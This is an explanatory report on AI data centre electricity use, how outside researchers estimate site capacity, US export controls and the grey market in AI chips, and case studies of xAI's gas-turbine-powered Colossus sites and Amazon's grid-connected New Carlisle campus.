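# The power demands of large AI data centres and the grey market in AI chips

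## How an AI data centre uses power, and which chips may be sold to whom

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The computers rely on accelerators, also called AI chips or GPUs, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100 of 2022 and the newer B200. Amazon designs Trainium for its own data centres, and the Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend. The largest campuses now hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators and draw as much electricity as a large city.

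Arranging this much electricity is slow because a utility may have to build substations, transmission lines and generating plants before it can serve one new customer. The best chips are hard to obtain in China because the United States has required a licence to export them there since October 2022. A grey market has developed in response, in which traders buy restricted chips in countries where the sale is legal and move them to buyers who could not have bought them from the maker. The most capable AI models require large amounts of electricity and many chips, so the supply of each limits who can build them.

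### From the chip to the campus

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. Energy is power multiplied by time. A hall of servers that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh), and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Utilities size their lines and generators for peak power. Energy use determines the bill, and national and world totals of electricity use are also given in units of energy.

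Nvidia rates its H100 chip at up to 700 watts, but the chip sits in a server, usually with seven others, and the server's ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans also draw power. To account for this equipment, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, multiplies the chips' own power by 1.82, which gives about 1,270 watts for each H100.

Servers sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 design holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kW, while a rack in a data centre that does no AI work commonly draws about 10 kW. Designers pack the chips together because data passes between them faster over short connections. Air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so operators run liquid through metal plates on the chips. The International Energy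 Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. It projects a further fourfold rise by 2027, when a single rack could have the peak demand of 65 households.

Each hall holds rows of racks, each building contains several halls, and the buildings on a campus share substations and a network. Engineers distinguish IT power from facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, including servers, switches and storage. Facility power also covers cooling, lighting and the losses in transformers and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of facility power to IT power. A site with a PUE of 1.2 needs 20% more power than its computing hardware does.

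Operators usually publish PUE as an average over the year, and Google's average across its data centres in 2025 was 1.09. For planning a grid connection, the relevant figure is the peak PUE, the ratio at full capacity, which is somewhat higher because cooling works hardest on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence about a site.

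With these numbers anyone can estimate the demand of a cluster from its chip count. Take 100,000 H100s:

- 100,000 chips × 1.3 kW = 130 MW of IT power
- 130 MW × 1.2 = 156 MW of facility power at an efficient site
- 130 MW × 1.4 = 182 MW at a less efficient one

So the cluster needs roughly 155 to 180 MW from the grid or its own generators. This estimate is slightly low, because the 1.3 kW figure covers little of the equipment that links the servers. Epoch AI adds 14% for that equipment, a factor taken from an Nvidia reference design. With that addition, the cluster needs about 148 MW for its IT equipment and 178 to 207 MW for the whole facility. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimates the power needs of a site of GB200 racks by multiplying chip power by 1.53 to cover the servers, then by 1.14 to cover all the IT equipment, and then by 1.4 to cover the whole facility. The combined factor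 is 2.44, so about 41% of the electricity entering such a site reaches the accelerators.

Estimating a site's annual energy use from its power capacity also requires an assumption about the share of that capacity it uses on average. A campus with 1,000 MW of facility power, running at 80% of capacity, uses 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8, or about 7 million MWh (7 TWh) a year. Its average draw is 800 MW, about the same as the city of San Diego's. Eighty per cent is at the top of the typical range given by Epoch AI, 60 to 80%, because chips are sometimes idle and need maintenance. At 60%, the campus would use 5.3 TWh a year.

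### Training, inference and the energy of one query

A data centre's accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by processing a large body of text and other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier training run takes around 10^26 arithmetic operations and a single response around 10^14. One training run therefore takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion responses. A billion people asking ten questions a day would receive that many responses in about a hundred days.

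Inference probably uses more electricity than training. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) compares one estimate for training Grok 4, a large model that xAI released in 2025, with the total for AI-focused data centres that year. The training run used about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of the 155 TWh total. This understates the electricity used for development, because companies also run experiments and train models that they never release. For the three developers that Ostrovsky discusses, the final training run made up less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development. But even if each large developer used several times 0.2% of the total for development, most of the electricity would still go to inference.

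Training and inference place different demands on the electrical system. In a training run, tens of thousands of chips compute a step at the same time and then exchange results before they start the next one. The run demands high power for weeks, but the chips' draw can drop and recover in unison during that time. Inference consists of many separate requests, so its load tends to follow the hours when people and their software are active. The IEA attributes large, rapid swings to both uses and describes server load changing by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Operators increasingly install batteries to absorb these swings.

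Neither training nor inference has to be near users. Training involves no users, and it benefits from having its chips close together, which favours a single large site. For inference, Epoch AI calculates that a signal in optical fibre takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel the 2,500 km from Texas to New York, while a model that writes 100 words a second needs ten seconds for a 1,000-word answer. Distance therefore adds very little to the wait for a language model's answer, though driverless cars and video games may need faster responses. Companies choose sites mainly by where they can get hundreds of megawatts soon, which in the United States has favoured Texas and other parts of the South and Midwest.

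Of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 lie within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026). This is probably because transmission lines, fibre and construction workers are also found near cities. Most of these campuses therefore share a regional grid, and sometimes the same air, with many people.

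Answering a single short question uses little energy. Ostrovsky estimated in July 2026 that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours (Wh), including a share of the energy used to develop the model. According to Our World in Data, Google published a figure from its own systems in 2025 of 0.24 Wh for the median text query to its Gemini model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query but didn't explain how the company arrived at it. These figures agree reasonably well given that they cover different things. A median is also a poor guide to total energy use, because a minority of very long requests can use most of the energy.

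Long requests have become much more common with agents, which are systems that let a model use software tools and carry out a task over many steps. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes how an agent breaks one problem into many calls to the model, along with tool calls, searches and checks of its own work. A single instruction from the user may lead to hundreds of calls. Each call can also use a lot of energy, because agents usually feed the record of their earlier steps back into the model, and longer inputs take much more energy to process. Our World in Data reports Epoch AI's estimates as 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT query, 2.5 Wh for one with 7,500 words of input and 40 Wh for one with 75,000 words.

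The IEA's 2026 estimates for agents are about 1.1 Wh for a standard request and about 50 Wh for one that involves extended reasoning. The second figure is some 200 times Google's median, and it counts only the electricity used by the GPUs, so the real gap is wider. A programmer who triggered a hundred extended-reasoning requests in a day would use 5 kWh, about a sixth of an average American household's daily use. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but total consumption has kept growing because people use the models more and give them heavier tasks.

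### The largest sites and how outsiders measure them

Companies rarely publish comparable capacity figures for working sites, so the best public ranking is an outside estimate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks New Carlisle in Indiana first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Amazon owns the site and the AI company Anthropic uses it. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI), follows with about 946 MW. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which the cloud company Oracle runs for OpenAI, has about 824 MW. By comparison, the International Energy Agency (IEA) gives 10 to 25 MW for a traditional data centre.

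Researchers at Epoch AI find sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. Seen from above, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The researchers then buy high-resolution images and look up permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an operator in the United States normally has to apply for an air-quality permit. The application lists the generators and their capacity, and may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

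The estimate usually starts from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. The Epoch AI model uses a cooling unit's type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans to predict how much heat it can remove. The researchers multiply that by the number of units and divide by an overhead factor, since the cooling also handles heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is IT power, and multiplying it by the peak PUE gives facility power. The researchers consider chip counts more reliable and use them instead when they know which chips a site contains and how many, as in the H100 example above.

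In some cases the researchers can check the model's result. Images of a Google building in Omaha show seven cooling towers with two fans each, for which the model gives 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. The cooling water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same amount. For one building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for the building's size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. Amazon's standard buildings are harder to assess because the cooling model does not cover them. They have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

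Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. The ranges for Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene each overlap more than half of it, so the order of the three sites is a best guess. The figures describe capacity, and a site may draw less power than that.

| Site | Estimated IT power | Range (factor of 1.4) | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
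|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 741–1,452 MW | 0.82 million H100e | about 800 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 676–1,324 MW | 1.1 million H100e | about 1,200 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 589–1,154 MW | 1.0 million H100e | about 1,200 |

The computing capacities in the table come from a separate dataset, in which Epoch AI forecast in June 2026 what each site would have running between late June and November. They are given in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in frontier training. A site's H100e figure is the combined peak rate of all its chips divided by the peak rate of one H100, which is 1,979 trillion of these operations a second. The unit makes different chips comparable, but it ignores memory and networking, which also affect how fast a model trains or answers.

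By this measure New Carlisle falls behind both of the smaller sites because it uses different chips. Amazon equips New Carlisle with its own Trainium accelerators, which provide about 800 H100e per megawatt, close to what a cluster of H100s would deliver. Colossus 2 and Abilene use Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, which performs about 50% more operations for the same electricity. The per-megawatt figures are rough, since the power estimates date from November and the computing figures are earlier forecasts, but the difference in dates alone would not easily explain so large a gap. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity.

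Better chips also explain why computing capacity grows faster than electricity demand. Since 2024, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that computing per megawatt at the record-holding sites rises by about 40% a year. An operator limited to older or weaker chips therefore needs more power for the same work than one who can buy the newest.

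Plans for the next two years are larger still. Epoch AI expects Fairwater Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028 and New Carlisle about 1,925 MW in the same year. Such dates tend to change. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Fairwater would be fully operational by September 2027.

### Data centres in the world's electricity use

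According to the IEA, the world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.5% of the electricity generated. Their consumption grew by 17% that year, while consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Our World in Data divides the 485 TWh into 155 for AI-focused sites and 330 for the rest, which handle email, video, banking and other online services. A campus using 7 TWh a year would account for about 1.4% of the 2025 total.

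The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined facility power of 20.4 GW. Running at 60 to 80% of capacity for a year, they would use between 107 and 143 TWh, nearly as much as all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Epoch AI estimates, with a wide margin of error, that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026.

Earlier in 2026 the IEA projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling. Its November projection, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), is slightly higher, at roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario, which assumes that governments carry out the policies they have announced. Some observers consider the IEA conservative about AI. The agency justifies its moderate projections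 by arguing that shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips will limit construction however much companies want to spend. S&P Global, a data company, also has a higher estimate than the IEA for 2025, at 788 TWh, and almost two-thirds of the difference comes from cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out.

Data centres strain a small number of grids because their 1.5% share of the world's electricity use is spread unevenly. They use about 5% of electricity in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. Demand on these grids is also growing faster than utilities are used to building.

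### The export rules and the grey market

Electricity is a minor part of an AI data centre's cost. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking. A company that can pay for the chips can usually pay for the power, even at a high price. But the United States government decides who may buy the best chips, so a company with enough money may still be unable to get them.

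The US government restricts chip sales through export controls run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. Anyone sending certain goods to certain countries or companies must first get a licence, which BIS can refuse. Before 2022, the measures affecting Chinese computing targeted chipmaking equipment or particular firms, such as Huawei, which the department put on its list of restricted entities in 2019. In October 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the department extended the controls to all advanced chips with certain technical characteristics, whoever the Chinese buyer was.

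The 2022 rule's limits covered both a chip's computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, exceeded them. Nvidia responded with the H800 and A800, versions for China with slower links and nearly the same computing power. In October 2023 the department tightened the rule to cover those chips too and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries from which chips might reach China. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker processor that stayed within the new limits. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s from 2024 on. By Epoch AI's count, these were equal to about 220,000 H100e, a fifth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

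In April 2025 the Commerce Department also required a licence for the H20, which closed the main legal route for Nvidia's accelerators into China. The government lifted the restriction that July and has changed the rules again since. According to the Epoch AI analysis, each tightening increased the reward for smuggling because Chinese demand remained.

Chip smuggling usually begins with a lawful sale. A company in a country where no licence is needed orders servers from a manufacturer or distributor and declares that it will use them itself. If it then sends them on to China, it commits what investigators call diversion, which means moving chips from a declared and permitted buyer or place to one that is not permitted. American controls still apply to the goods after they leave the United States, so a server shipped legally to Southeast Asia needs a licence to go on to China. Shipping it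 without one breaks US law, and so does lying about the buyer or destination to obtain the server.

Selling export-controlled chips is not a crime in China, as Epoch AI notes, and brokers there can look for customers fairly openly, even though exporting the chips may have been a crime under US law. US prosecutors can charge the people who arranged the export, if they can reach them, but have little power over a buyer who never leaves China. The term "grey market" refers to the trade in chips outside the maker's authorised channels, and covers the whole chain from the diverted shipment abroad to the sale in a Chinese city.

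Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing any. A developer in Beijing can rent time on accelerators in another country and use them over a network, which is known as remote access. As of April 2026, US rules generally permitted this as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not intend a prohibited use. The chips stay in the declared country with the declared owner, so they are not diverted, and estimates of smuggling do not include this computing capacity.

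## Colossus in Memphis: generating power on site to build faster

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, built two of the largest AI data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and called them Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026 and now calls the business SpaceXAI. At both sites the company ran gas turbines to get electricity sooner than the public grid could provide it. This practice, known as on-site generation, let xAI build unusually fast. It also led to a federal lawsuit over whether a power plant needs an air permit if its turbines stand on trailers.

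### Colossus 1 and the grid

In 2024 xAI chose a vacant Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis for its first site. Reusing the building saved months of construction, and the company says it finished the first stage in 122 days. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had the computing capacity of 25,000 H100s on 11 August 2024 and of 100,000 three weeks later. By its estimates, capacity reached 200,000 in February 2025 and 280,000 that July.

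The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that serves the region, approved 150 MW for the site in November 2024, two months after the site reached 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size needs 180 to 210 MW, and xAI covered the shortfall with leased gas turbines. The company installed them before it had air permits, arguing that they were temporary. It later received permits for 15 turbines but ran as many as 35, according to *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), a summary of a CNBC documentary.

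xAI had planned to run Colossus 1 without the grid, and by the same account this failed because the data centre's load was wrecking the turbines. A turbine and its generator have to spin at a nearly constant speed, which the load swings of a training run make difficult. The company went back to TVA for a larger supply and kept gas units and batteries as backup. Owen's account is second-hand and doesn't include any measurements of the load, but the problem it describes is a plausible one for a training cluster.

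### What waiting would have cost

A grid connection for hundreds of megawatts commonly takes several years, while a company can set up trailer-mounted turbines in weeks. For Colossus 2, the xAI subsidiary MZX Tech bought a plot in Southaven, Mississippi, in July 2025. It had three turbines there on 1 August and 18 by the end of October, with a combined output of 400.5 MW according to its consultants. These dates come from emails between the consultants and the state regulator that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed in court with its *Complaint* (2026).

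The reason for hurrying is revenue. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, cites an estimate by Cleanview, a firm that tracks the industry's energy use, that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, delaying the 946 MW of Colossus 2 by a year would cost $9 billion to $11 billion in sales. xAI may well earn less per megawatt, because the estimate is for the industry and much of the site's capacity goes to training, but even a small part of that sum would pay for many turbines.

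The turbines are inefficient. Small ones turn roughly 35 to 40% of the energy in the gas into electricity, while a large combined-cycle plant reaches about 60% because it uses the hot exhaust to make steam that drives a second turbine. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, the fuel for one megawatt-hour costs $34 to $39 in a small turbine and about $23 in a combined-cycle plant. A megawatt of computing that earns $10 million a year brings in about $1,140 an hour, so the extra fuel costs only 1 to 1.5% of the revenue.

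Permanent plants also cost little compared with the chips. In 2025 developers were quoting $2,000 or more per kilowatt for a new combined-cycle plant, which is at least $2 billion per gigawatt, against about $38 billion for the data centre. But the turbines are hard to get. GE Vernova, the main American manufacturer, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 GW, or four years of output at the 20 GW a year it planned to reach in mid-2026. A company can avoid this queue by leasing trailer-mounted units, but only while their owners have some to spare. One gigawatt takes nearly 40 units at about 26 MW each, the average at Southaven in July 2026.

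### The power plant in Southaven

Colossus 2 stands in the Whitehaven neighbourhood of Memphis, just north of the state line, and its main power plant is on the other side. The gas therefore burns in Mississippi, under the supervision of that state's Department of Environmental Quality, while the electricity goes to Tennessee. Computing capacity and turbines grew together:

| Date | Computing capacity of Colossus 2 | Gas turbines at Southaven |
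|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | none yet | 3 |
| October 2025 | 280,000 H100e | 18 (about 400 MW) |
| January 2026 | 280,000 H100e | 27 (at least 495 MW) |
| April 2026 | 560,000 H100e | at least 27 |
| July 2026 | 1.1 million H100e (forecast) | 69 (about 1,775 MW) |

The computing figures come from Epoch AI. The turbine counts up to April come from the NAACP's filing, which relies on the consultants' emails and on aerial and satellite photographs. The July figures come from Gaffney.

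Outsiders learned of the later growth piecemeal. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported 57 turbines in June, citing court filings. In mid-July, Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) reported 59, citing the regulator's emails. The regulator's count reached 69 the same month.

Epoch AI usually adds 40% for cooling and losses, so 946 MW of IT power corresponds to about 1,320 MW for the whole facility. The turbines' capacity in July was about a third higher. A plant that is a data centre's only source of power needs spare turbines, because turbines stop for maintenance and produce less in hot weather. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach its full size of about 1,531 MW of IT power in 2027, which would mean roughly 2,140 MW for the whole facility.

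In March 2026 the regulator approved permits for several permanent turbines and allowed xAI to use trailer-mounted ones until those were ready, according to a letter from Governor Tate Reeves reported in *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*. At the end of July the company agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary units by 2027, Nguyen (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. Permanent turbines or the grid must therefore replace the whole temporary fleet while the site grows by more than half.

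### Whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

Under the federal Clean Air Act, a company must have a permit before it builds a major new source of air pollution. At Southaven, a source is major if it has the potential to emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The company must show by modelling that the plant will not push pollution in the surrounding air above federal limits, and the plant must use the best available pollution controls. The public can also comment on the application. This process takes time, so a company trying to build quickly would want to avoid it.

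On 25 July 2025 an xAI vice president wrote to the Mississippi regulator about the company's plans for turbines. The regulator replied four days later that the turbines would not need permits. It considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months, as Stan (2026) recounts in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The first three arrived on 1 August. xAI's main defence has been that it relied on the regulator's reply.

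The NAACP and its Mississippi branch, represented by two environmental groups, the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April 2026. Their lawyers argue that Mississippi's federally approved rules exempt mobile sources but not temporary ones, and that "mobile" refers to cars, trains, construction machines and other equipment that pollutes while it moves. Federal emission standards for turbines support this reading of "mobile", since they treat a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even when it is mounted on a vehicle. The lawyers also cite the concrete pads, transformers, gas lines and two buildings at the site as signs that xAI meant to stay.

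By the summer of 2026, the regulator's 12-month limit was becoming a problem for the company. Nguyen reported the removal agreement on 31 July, one day before the first three turbines would have been on site for a year. Any of the first 18 turbines still there at the end of October would also have passed the limit.

### Emissions, noise and the air in the region

The plaintiffs estimate that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the threshold for a permit. Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form smog. The estimate also includes 180 tons of fine particles, which can damage the heart and lungs, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. That is nearly double the 10 tons of formaldehyde at which separate federal rules for hazardous pollutants apply.

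These figures describe what the turbines could emit. Actual emissions depend on how many run and for how long. Thermal photographs from 31 October 2025 showed that at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site were running. By November 2026, the site had more turbines and the alleged figures had risen to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The increase is roughly in line with the rise in generating capacity since January.

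xAI did install some pollution controls. The 14 smallest of the first 27 turbines have selective catalytic reduction, in which ammonia and a catalyst convert nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. These units supply 182 of the 495 MW. The other 13 rely on water injection, which lowers the temperature of the flame so that less nitrogen oxide forms, but generally cleans the exhaust less thoroughly. A permit review would have decided whether that was good enough.

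The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is about a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles are Black, according to Stanciuc, as are 39% of Southaven's residents, according to the lawsuit. The plaintiffs describe a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs to sleep. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby with her husband and children, told Gaffney that they could not afford to move. The company built a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney still heard a constant drone in the neighbourhood. Residents have brought a separate class action over the noise, claiming lost sleep and lower property values.

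The air-quality measurements in the lawsuit come from fixed monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven. For several years these monitors have recorded more ground-level ozone than the federal standard allows, and the number of high-ozone days in the county has risen since 2019. DeSoto County is still officially classed as meeting the standard. The readings show that the region had an ozone problem before the plant opened, which makes additional nitrogen oxides a reasonable worry, but they cannot show how much the plant has added. Ozone forms in the air from several pollutants, often some distance from where they were released, and traffic and other industry contribute to it. To isolate the plant's effect, researchers would need long-term measurements upwind and downwind, along with records of when the turbines ran.

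### The EPA and the courts

In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that turbines of this kind need permits before they can run. Nearly two weeks later the news organisation Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant and found unpermitted turbines running. Simon (2026) published the images in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*. The agency did not take xAI to court, so the NAACP used a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens sue polluters.

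The plaintiffs want the judge to stop the unpermitted turbines until xAI has permits and adequate controls. In May, the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked for this to happen before the trial. The plaintiffs also want penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. By Cleanview's estimate, four or five megawatts of computing earn that much in a day. Even if the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would equal the revenue from at most about 125 MW, so the injunction is the greater threat to the company.

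In June the US Department of Justice sided with xAI. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, it asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then to have it dismissed. It argued that shutting down the power for Colossus 2 would threaten national security and American progress in AI. The Pentagon's head of AI stated under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. In July the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, also backed the effort to end the lawsuit, as Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, even though the lawsuit's central claim matched the agency's own ruling in January.

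In *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*, Laura Thoms, Earthjustice's director of enforcement, rejected the security argument and called the government's move an attempt to protect wealthy technology companies from pollution law. In October, the government asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, and xAI pressed the security argument further in a supporting brief. The company told the court that the American military was using Grok to select targets in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

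On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi let the Justice Department join the case but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it does have this power, as Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

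On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan and that citizen suits of this kind are constitutional. She accepted that the state regulator had clearly told xAI it needed no permits, but found that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court. The ruling removes the company's main legal argument but does not order any turbine to stop. Bot Mutiny notes in *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) that the ruling also does not decide whether xAI broke the law.

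### Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1

SpaceX still owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, as its user. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of the site's computing capacity, which it gave as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), dated 6 May, gives the same number of chips and lists them as a mix of H100s, H200s and the newer GB200s. Dividing the power by the number of chips gives about 1.4 kW per chip, close to what an H100 needs once its server and network are included.

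Anthropic needed the capacity quickly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annualised rate in the first quarter, Axios reported in *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Renting a finished site gave the company 300 MW within a month, faster than even xAI had built.

At the time of the agreement, Axios reported that xAI's own work would continue at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's data now list SpaceXAI, the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic as users there. The two companies' statements in May covered only Colossus 1, so Epoch AI's listing is the only evidence that Anthropic uses the second site.

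## New Carlisle, Indiana: buying a gigawatt from the public grid

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, a small town in northern Indiana, has about the same power capacity as Colossus 2 but takes its electricity from the public grid instead of running its own turbines. The local utility, Indiana Michigan Power (I&M), belongs to American Electric Power, one of the largest electricity companies in the United States. A customer this large changes what the utility has to build and can raise electricity prices for people several states away. State and federal regulators and the companies are still arguing over who should pay.

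### The campus

New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres in three states that run Anthropic's Claude models on Trainium2 chips. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Claude was using a million of these chips by late October 2025. About half of them were in Indiana, according to a remark that the head of Amazon's cloud division made that month. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses the remark to check its own timeline of the site, which rests mainly on satellite images:

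| Date | Buildings in use | IT power | Computing capacity | Estimated capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW | 300,000 H100e | $15.1 billion |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW | 471,000 H100e | $23.7 billion |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW | 686,000 H100e | $34.5 billion |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | $39.3 billion |
| March 2028 (forecast) | 32 | 1,925 MW | 1.75 million H100e | $72.9 billion |

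The dates are approximate. For the two newest buildings, Epoch AI assumed work starts about five months after the roof is completed, then added four months because the cooling units beside them looked unfinished. The first seven buildings held about 500,000 chips and needed 398 MW, or 0.8 kW per chip. At that rate, the campus now has around 1.3 million chips. Epoch AI expects the next 14 buildings to use the newer Trainium3, which would more than double the site's computing capacity and increase its IT power by 86%.

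Amazon announced the campus as an $11 billion investment, much less than Epoch AI's estimate. The $11 billion probably excludes most of the computers. At Epoch AI's usual cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, everything except servers and networking comes to about $12 billion.

DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) puts the site's final demand at 2.2 GW. This is close to Epoch AI's forecast of 1,925 MW of IT power, which comes to 2.3 GW at a peak PUE of 1.2. I&M's customers together needed about 4,000 MW at their peak in 2023, so the finished campus alone would raise that peak by more than half. The utility expected its peak to reach about 8,000 MW by 2030, mostly because of data centres, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

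Amazon says it matched all the electricity it used in 2023 and 2024 with renewable energy. Companies usually do this by buying as many megawatt-hours of renewable electricity over a year as they consume. But the campus still needs power on a windless winter evening, and I&M must have plants available to supply it. Data centres also keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and Epoch AI found plans for 238 of them at one Project Rainier site.

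### From a request to a connection

A company that wants hundreds of megawatts first sends the local utility a request that gives a location, a maximum demand and a schedule for reaching it. It may send requests to several utilities for the same data centre while deciding where to build, so adding up all the requests overstates future demand.

The utility's engineers add the new load to a computer model of the network. They check whether any line or transformer would overload on the hottest and coldest days, and whether the others could carry the load if one failed. They then list the upgrades needed, with the cost and likely completion date of each.

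The utility also reports large loads to PJM Interconnection, which operates the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity market for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Each year, utilities submit the loads they expect, and PJM decides how many to include in its forecast. There is no queue for new loads, as PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains. For the next few years of the forecast, PJM looks for a firm commitment, such as a signed service agreement, and it treats later projects as less certain. In 2026 it also required utilities to ask their customers about duplicate requests.

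A campus like the one in New Carlisle connects directly to the transmission network, because the lines that serve ordinary streets carry only a few megawatts each. The utility builds a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and may have to build or strengthen lines many miles away. The utility can easily charge a customer for a substation that nobody else uses. There is more argument over who should pay for upgrades to the shared network, since other customers benefit from them too.

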